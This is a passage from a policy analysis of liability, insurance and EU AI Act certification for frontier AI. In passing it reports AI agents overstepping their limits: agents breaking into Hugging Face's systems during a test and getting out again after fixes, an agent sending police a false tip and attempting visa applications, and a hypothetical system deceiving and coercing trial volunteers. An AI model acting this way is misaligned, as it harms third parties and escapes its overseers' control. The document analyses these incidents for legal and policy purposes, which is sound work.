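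The old proposal would not have helped the firm much either. Its presumption was about causation, which the firm could probably prove from the logs, and the firm would still have had to prove fault. Its disclosure rule covered high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines mostly by intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. An unreleased general-purpose agent has no such intended use. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing would address the problem more directly than reviving the 2022 text.

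### Does product liability make products safer?

Whether Europe should extend liability depends partly on whether liability prevents harm or only compensates victims afterwards. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubted that it prevents much harm. They argued that companies selling widely used goods already have good reasons to make them safe, because regulators set standards and bad publicity drives away buyers. They also noted that victims often have insurance that pays their medical bills, and estimated that each dollar reaching a victim through a lawsuit costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They reviewed studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines and found little sign that liability had improved safety.

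In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators, and that a shortage of studies showing a benefit does not prove there is none. They also argued that, beyond deterrence and insurance, the law serves to let an injured person hold the responsible company to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that this purpose still has to justify its cost.

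Their argument is weaker for frontier AI than for household goods such as lawnmowers. Regulators have inspected and tested household goods for decades but have only begun to do so with chatbots, and users cannot easily tell which chatbot is more dangerous. Chatbots have received intense publicity, though, much of it from the lawsuits.

Small aircraft provide the clearest natural experiment on how liability affects safety. American production fell from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that the probability of an accident then fell by about 13.6%, although it should have risen if liability had been keeping those aircraft safe. Owners who could no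 longer sue the manufacturer retired old aircraft, flew less at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

This result does not transfer easily to chatbots. The 1994 law applied to aircraft that the manufacturer had designed and sold decades earlier, so the result mainly reflects how owners behave when they lose the right to sue. Pilots are trained adults who can make a flight safer, but a 14-year-old attached to a chatbot has much less power to protect himself, and would not take more care just because his mother could not sue. A chatbot's maker can also change every copy overnight, so the threat of a lawsuit can improve a product that people are already using.

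Liability can also do harm further up the supply chain, which is where *Garcia* placed Google. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont sold a small firm called Vitek a few cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant it made. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, as did other firms. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large fall in new implant patents afterwards. An AI developer that faced similar suits might refuse to supply its models to companion apps, which might be a good outcome, but it might also refuse to supply mental health services that could have helped people.

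OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products after being sued. OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts after the Raine suit, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. Lawmakers, regulators and journalists were pressing both companies in the same months, so it is unclear how much the suits contributed. Secret settlements make this harder to find out. They also weaken any deterrent, because rival developers deciding how much to spend on safeguards cannot see what Character.AI and Google paid.

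## Strict liability, insurance and caps for very large harms

Bankruptcy can weaken deterrence even more than secret settlements do. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character Technologies, which had agreed in January to settle the Garcia case, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims usually share what is left after secured lenders are paid.

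Limited assets also affect what a company spends on safety before anything goes wrong. If a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that halves the risk would spare the public $250 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so liability alone does not justify buying it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Its managers may have other reasons to avoid a disaster, but larger damages awards will not add to them, because the company loses the same $50 billion whether a court orders it to pay $500 billion or $5 trillion.

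### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that because courts cannot make developers pay for uninsurable catastrophes, they should make developers pay for creating uninsurable risks. Courts would collect this money before any catastrophe, in lawsuits over smaller accidents.

One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them. But the episode also shows that the company deployed a system it could not control, and a system that waited might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Weil wants the court to add punitive damages for that larger danger.

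For the $50 billion developer, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the harm that nobody could collect. This is $450 billion, which at a probability of 0.1% has an expected value of $450 million.
2. Estimate how likely the same flaw is to show itself first in an accident the company can pay for. Suppose the chance is 10% and the accident does $10 million of damage.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. The court should award $4.5 billion in punitive damages when the small accident happens.

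The developer's expected liability for the catastrophe now matches the expected harm. If the $100 million safeguard halves the chance of both accidents, it cuts the developer's expected liability by about $250 million, so it is worth buying. The method works only if warning accidents are much more likely than catastrophes. A developer with $50 billion cannot pay a larger award, so the chance of a warning accident must be at least 0.9%, nine times the chance of the catastrophe.

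Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of danger, but Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. That would be $90 million here, 2% of what the calculation requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which would include nearly everyone hurt by a catastrophe.

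Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. Later decisions make it doubtful that this reasoning would succeed in a case about danger to the whole public. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

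A court would also need a probability for something that has never happened. Weil points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly acknowledged such risks. Their statements may persuade a jury that the danger is real, but they do not give its probability, and an award based on 0.1% would be ten times one based on 0.01%.

Punitive damages for near misses also require someone to sue. The break-in at Hugging Face is close to what Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face has not sued. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and had tried to fill in visa applications. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the applications were too incomplete to process. With almost no loss to compensate, a court would have almost no compensatory damages on which to base punitive ones. Kahn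 reports that Anthropic told the governments involved only months after the events, and that the White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents. Without such disclosure, many near misses would never lead to lawsuits.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's approach is easier to use if the victim of a small accident does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability removes that burden only for defective products that a company has put on the market. An older form of strict liability covers dangerous conduct even when nothing is sold, so it could apply to AI that a company uses internally. It goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. American courts have applied it to blasting and the storage of explosives.

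Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity qualifies for strict liability if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An older version, which many courts still follow, lists six factors, including the activity's location and its value to the community. The judge, rather than the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

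Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, compares advanced AI to blasting, where debris can land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. He argues that models are becoming better at breaking into computers and that guardrails on a system that accepts any input will always be imperfect. He suggests that a hosting provider and a user could each be liable for the whole loss. He concedes that courts have applied strict liability to physical harm rather than stolen data, so it would fit an attack on a hospital's equipment much better than the attack on Hugging Face.

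Supporters of strict liability also think that negligence law is too narrow. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, a court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy vehicle justified the extra danger to others. The post predicts that courts in AI cases will likewise check whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, without considering whether it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider that question itself, because it must pay for the harm whether or not it was careful.

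The most serious argument against strict liability is that ordinary care may be enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because the leak came from somebody's carelessness with the car, and ordinary care could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues blame the Hugging Face break-in on missing safeguards and a hasty restart, which supports the same conclusion for AI. But the agents found another way out soon after OpenAI closed the first gaps, which suggests that care may not be enough. A plaintiff who wants strict liability therefore has to argue that even a careful company could not reliably contain its models, which is close to the excuse that OpenAI's critics reject.

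Common use is another difficulty, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The Institute's commentary treats electricity supply as common even though one company may run all the wires, because most people are connected to it. A judge who described the activity as "providing AI models" would probably find it common too. But only a handful of companies test the hacking ability of unreleased models with the safeguards off, and if harm occurs during such a test, describing the activity as that kind of testing is more convincing.

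AI also has social value that its developers do not capture, a problem Ramakrishnan discusses in the Yale Journal on Regulation in connection with misuse. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefits and $3 billion of harm, and its developer earns $2 billion. A developer that must pay for all the harm will withdraw the model, even though society would have gained $7 billion. This objection is strong for everyday harms but much weaker for catastrophes, where a developer pays only a fraction of the loss.

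The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, published a model bill in July that largely avoids the objection by imposing strict liability only when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the developer holds the evidence. That is a good reason to drop the requirement to prove either, but the bill applies only to the harms that developers are least able to pay for. Even if the $50 billion developer were certain to lose in court, its expected liability would still be $50 million. The group's summary also refers to those who "develop and release" such systems, which may leave out harm during internal use.

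Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Legislatures could impose it, but Kahn warns that doing so might curtail open-source AI and push developers to enter their customers' lines of business. A developer that publishes model weights earns little from strangers' use of them and cannot supervise that use. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work itself.

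### Nuclear power's insurance pool

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, utilities and equipment makers said they would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. A government study published in 1957 put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Insurers jointly offered $60 million of cover per reactor, a very large sum for one risk at the time. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy that cover, added a government guarantee of $500 million, and capped everyone's total liability at $560 million, the sum of the two.

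Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, but it has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another forty. From 1975 it replaced the government guarantee with money from the industry. Each large plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments total a little over $16 billion. Operators pay in instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount from them would take more than six years.

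In exchange for the cap, the Act makes claims easier. One policy covers anyone who may be liable, including suppliers, so victims do not have to work out whose mistake caused the accident. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also give up defences based on fault. The commission declined to do so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Even so, insurers opened a local office within days and paid living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. About 2,000 people who blamed the accident for illnesses got nothing, because courts found too little evidence that radiation had harmed them.

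In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), opponents of a new plant argued that the cap took away victims' rights without a fair exchange. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, reasoning that an assured fund was a fair substitute for lawsuits against a company that might be unable to pay.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators avoid the cost of insuring against losses above it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how likely a very large accident is, which nobody can measure well.

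Whether the cap is a subsidy also depends on what the capped operator is compared with. It is a subsidy if the alternative is a company that could pay any judgment. But a real utility with $5 billion of assets would go bankrupt, and the Act gives victims three times as much as they could get from those assets. Japan's experience supports the comparison with a real utility. Its law put no limit on an operator's liability, but the government's estimate of the costs of the 2011 Fukushima accident passed 20 trillion yen (nearly $190 billion at the time), and Tepco survived only because the state took it over and financed the compensation.

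Copying the nuclear figures for AI would make matters worse. A $16 billion cap would cut the $50 billion developer's possible loss by two-thirds and its expected liability from $50 million to at most $16 million. A cap benefits victims only if the fund behind it is larger than what the company could have paid alone. Compulsory insurance also needs somebody to enforce it. Nuclear operators need a federal licence to run a reactor, and the licence requires insurance, but frontier developers need no licence to train a model.

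### Vaccines and compensation without fault

Vaccine makers faced many individual claims rather than one enormous accident. In the early 1980s, parents sued over injuries they blamed on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986.

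Families must first bring their claims against the government in a special federal court. A table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose they must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, families have to prove that the vaccine caused them, but they never have to prove that the maker was at fault. The fund covers medical care and lost earnings, pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and usually pays the family's lawyers even if the claim fails. A tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents finances the fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion.

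The maker pays nothing extra for each injury, so the scheme loses most of liability's deterrent effect and relies on drug regulators instead. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act also bars lawsuits claiming that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit, while the Price-Anderson amounts rise with inflation every five years.

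Vaccinated children protect others, and the maker earns nothing for that. AI companies can make a similar argument about the social benefit of their products. But the vaccine scheme depends on knowing which injuries a vaccine causes, at what rate and how quickly. No comparable table of injuries exists for AI, and the regulators who would have to replace the deterrent effect of lawsuits are far less established. A levy could still pay for frequent, similar losses, such as theft by an AI agent from its user's bank account, but it would not work for a single catastrophe whose losses exceeded the fund.

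### Insurers step back

Insurance can improve safety when insurers inspect customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

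Insurers worry most that AI losses will be correlated. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so premiums from many houses pay for the few that burn. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb, in layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act. It also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers have a basis for setting prices.

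Exclusions may leave a business that uses AI with losses its policy once covered, but do not by themselves make the developer pay. A company that expects to owe nothing has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause unless they are liable.

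Two proposals would make AI developers share liability for one another's accidents, as reactor operators do. One, in a Lawfare article, would hold frontier companies jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt rival cannot pay, on the model of the state associations that cover the policies of failed insurers. If five developers with $50 billion each joined such a scheme, victims of the $500 billion accident could collect up to $250 billion, five times as much as from one company. The developer that caused the accident would still lose only its own $50 billion, so its direct incentive to prevent accidents would not change, but its four rivals would have good reason to watch it.

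Within months of Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one threatened them all. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The proposal's weakness is that AI developers would be showing their closest rivals how their models work, whereas reactor operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing safety lessons.

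### Who should have a shield?

OpenAI has asked for limits on liability more than once. In March 2025 it proposed liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, for companies that voluntarily let the federal government review their models, as Insurance Journal reported. In 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for mass harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told legislators that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" was the wrong approach, according to Quartz (2026). The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules. Anthropic backed a rival bill (Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

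SB 3444 would remove the $50 billion developer's remaining $50 million of expected liability whenever ordinary carelessness caused the harm. Price-Anderson at least gave victims an assured fund in return for limiting their claims. A law that protects developers from liability without such a fund leaves victims to rely on public money or their own insurance.

OpenAI took a different position in June 2026 with *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, its terms include liability and "no blanket safe harbors", and in exchange Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the federal rules would build on recent and pending state laws. If the preemption clause were broad enough to cover injury lawsuits, as the one in the medical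 device statute was, it could work as a safe harbour regardless of what the rest of the law said.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed any liability exemption for AI labs. On 15 September 2026 he told a House committee that holding developers responsible for their products would do more for safety than anything else, and that the labs were asking to escape this responsibility. He spoke days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. That sounds like protection for rivals who discuss safety, probably from competition law, which is far narrower than immunity for causing a disaster. Bessent's description fits the Illinois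 bill much better. A mutual insurer would probably need a waiver like the one Amodei requested to work.

Six days later Bessent said on CNBC that the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a liability shield, which he called good business for them and bad for the public (Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He is right that a shield would weaken the incentive to be careful. But even without one, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so his policy deals with harms the company can pay for and does little about the larger ones he was describing.

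Congress has so far concentrated on making AI developers easier to sue. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to make companies liable when their AI agents hack other people's systems (Lopez 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). A House Democrat has also circulated a draft bill to help injured people sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, Hugging Face would have had a simpler claim against OpenAI in July, for a sum OpenAI could easily have paid. To cover a $500 billion accident, Congress would also need to require insurance or an industry pool in advance.

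## Product certification in the EU AI Act and medical device clearance

Liability and insurance attach a financial cost to accidents, while product certification tries to prevent them by requiring companies to show that a product is safe enough before they sell it. The EU modelled much of the AI Act on its system for certifying goods such as toys and lifts. In the United States, more than a thousand AI products have reached the market through the procedure for clearing medical devices, and the EU's code of practice for frontier models contains a similar rule.

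### The European method for goods

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, used to write technical specifications into its laws. Governments had to agree unanimously on each one, which could take ten years for a single product. In May 1985 they adopted the New Approach, and the EU still uses an updated version of it for most manufactured goods.

Under this method, legislation sets only *essential requirements*, the results a product must achieve. Toy law, for example, bans toys for children under three from having parts they could choke on. Private standards bodies, where manufacturers' engineers do much of the work, then write the tests. The toy standard uses a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, and a part that fits inside it fails. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, a company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities must assume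 its product meets the law unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and prove safety in another way, but this usually costs more.

For most goods, the manufacturer tests the product itself, files the results, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. More dangerous products, such as lifts and implants, need a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national government has authorised to do this work. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. National inspectors carry out market surveillance, which means testing products already on sale and ordering companies to withdraw unsafe ones.

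This division of labour lets politicians agree on aims without arguing about technical details, and lets engineers update a test without a new law. But what the law requires in practice depends on the tests, and the public has little say in them. Until recently people often had to pay to read the standards that contain them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give the public free access to four standards, three of them about toys, because such standards form part of EU law.

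### What a notified body missed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its silicone breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, began certifying PIP's quality system in 1997. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which would have shown what PIP was buying. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before inspections. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in 65 countries had received the implants.

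Mas received a four-year prison sentence. PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV, which replied that PIP had deceived it too. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had to make surprise visits, test products or read business records only if it had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

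PIP's fraud worked because TÜV certified documents that did not match the product. The fee arrangement made this worse, since manufacturers pay their certifier and one that asks awkward questions can lose the customer. In 2017 the EU tightened the law on medical devices, requiring surprise inspections at least once every five years and tests on samples. It also made the certifiers, known as notified bodies, qualify again. Many did not, and manufacturers had to wait for the rest. In 2023 the EU extended many old certificates to 2027 or 2028 to prevent shortages of devices.

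An outside assessor who only reads an AI developer's own test results is in much the same position as TÜV was with PIP's files. To do better, the assessor would have to run the model and compare it with the one customers use. Few organisations can do that for a frontier model, so the shortage of qualified certifiers could be worse than it was for medical devices.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

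The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans some practices and applies the EU's method for regulating goods to *high-risk* systems. These are either safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

The essential requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company must complete a conformity assessment, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database before selling it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself. It may also decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasons and registers the system.

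Europeans already rely on manufacturers' self-assessment for kettles and most toys. But a toy maker and an inspector who test the same part in the cylinder used to check for choking hazards will get the same answer. A requirement that a recruitment tool have "appropriate" accuracy and suitable training data leaves far more to the company's judgment. Standards are supposed to reduce that discretion, so their absence is more serious for AI than it would be for kettles.

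The Act also borrows the idea of *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider designs and markets a system. This works for a product such as a hospital ventilator, which buyers use for one purpose. But suppose a company sells a chatbot as a writing assistant, and a manager at a small hotel uses it to rank job applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk when the company sold it, but the manager has changed its purpose to one that is. Under the Act, the hotel therefore becomes the provider and takes on a manufacturer's duties, including documenting training data it has never seen. The chatbot's developer must cooperate with the hotel unless it has clearly forbidden such uses, which it can do with a sentence in its terms.

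The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes intended purpose more important by specifying that an AI component performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that a provider sells to improve convenience or performance falls outside the definition.

The same regulation takes a different approach to systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It bans systems intended for this purpose, and also any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying it intended the product for art students. This test suits general-purpose AI much better than intended purpose does, and legislators could use it for other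 known dangers.

### Late standards and later deadlines

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that supervise companies and certifiers. Regulation 2026/1744 gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to begin.

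| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines and other enforcement for those models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent | none | December 2026 |

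The postponement gives companies an incentive to release systems early. If a company sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The rule comes from the regulation of physical goods, where a factory should not have to scrap a production line overnight. Software companies change their products all the time, so the exemption may not last long, but until it ends they have a reason to avoid significant improvements.

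The regulation also lets notified bodies that already certify other products assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, half a year before the duties for products begin, so these bodies will need an AI designation by the time most manufacturers want a certificate.

A legislator who adopts the New Approach depends on the standards bodies' timetable. Toy makers had decades of tests to draw on in 1985, but AI engineers had few agreed tests for human oversight or discrimination when the Act passed, so committees could not easily write standards for them.

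### A separate chapter for general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added rules for models not built for a particular use.

The certification method used for goods does not fit general-purpose AI models, because they have no defined task to test against. Wang and colleagues note that evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people give the model. If a model passes a reasoning test, a hospital still knows little about whether it will summarise a patient's notes correctly.

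The chapter therefore puts duties directly on the developer. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control.

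The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change this number, unlike the EPA with its tonnage thresholds. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, points out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) that providers of smaller general-purpose models have no comparable duty to monitor them after release. If the Commission misjudged which models are dangerous, it would therefore have little information about the ones it had missed.

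Developers of general-purpose AI models have a *Code of Practice* instead of standards. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, and it was published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. The Code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, but they can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Other developers have to show compliance another way.

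The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer to write a framework for managing systemic risk, assess each model under it, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also make specific people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking those risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

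Much of the Code of Practice relies on enterprise risk management, which Kaminski describes as leaving a company to find and reduce its own risks. An AI developer largely chooses the level of risk at which it will stop, whereas a toy maker must use a cylinder of fixed width to test for small parts. That discretion may be unavoidable when the developer knows more about the model than anyone else, but how strict the Code is will depend on how willing the AI Office is to challenge the developer's choices.

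### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

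On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The topics included security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The Commission wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models.

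The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing them, but a spokesperson said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety out of 140 in the office. The office has tools for finding out what developers do not disclose voluntarily, including a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's model.

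The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act*, looks to competition law for lessons about how the Commission will use these powers. The Commission enforces competition law thoroughly but slowly. It opened its Google Shopping case in 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017. A model can become obsolete within a year, so a decision after seven years would punish a developer without protecting anyone from the model. The Commission's powers to obtain access and order safeguards therefore matter more than the fine, if it uses them early.

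### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

A company under investigation can first argue that the Act does not apply. The Act, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI could cite both, because its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved an unreleased research model.

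Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees the EU AI Act as "product legislation". The Act applies when a product is placed on the market or put into service, so it is unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over a model when neither has happened. The European Product Liability Directive has the same gap.

The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The Act's text gives this some support. According to a practice note on Lexis+, a legal research service, developers must document training and testing and tell the regulator if they expect a model to cross the computing threshold. Such duties would make little sense if the Act applied only from release.

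The lifecycle argument still depends on the model eventually being released. If a company sells a model in 2027, the Commission can reasonably ask how it tested that model in 2026, but the duties don't apply to a model the company never sells. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating later versions that a developer builds from the same main training run as one model. A research model could therefore be covered if it shares its training run with a product on sale in Europe, and the Commission can ask the developer whether it does.

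Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research sets out another route in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". A recital, or explanatory passage, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. Pistillo argues that a model could therefore come under the Act when staff start using it for real work, even if no customer ever uses it.

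This argument has two limits. First, the same recital excludes a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An AI agent that writes the code for a company's next commercial model arguably does not qualify for this exclusion, since its work is essential to the product. Second, a company that uses the agent only in San Francisco has not obviously put it into service in the EU.

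Pistillo reads the scientific research exemption narrowly because it requires research to be the model's "sole" purpose, and another recital separates scientific research from research to develop products. The Act defines neither term, so he looks to EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. If a court followed that comparison, an agent that had escaped onto the open internet would be hard to describe as research under controlled conditions. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, so a judge could also conclude that legislators left the exemption broad on purpose.

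The exemption for testing before release is harder to avoid than the one for scientific research, because it also covers commercial development and applies even if the test goes badly. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators presumably had planned trials in mind, such as having a recruitment tool rank actual applicants. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches strangers' computers has become a real-world test, but a developer would reply that this was an accident.

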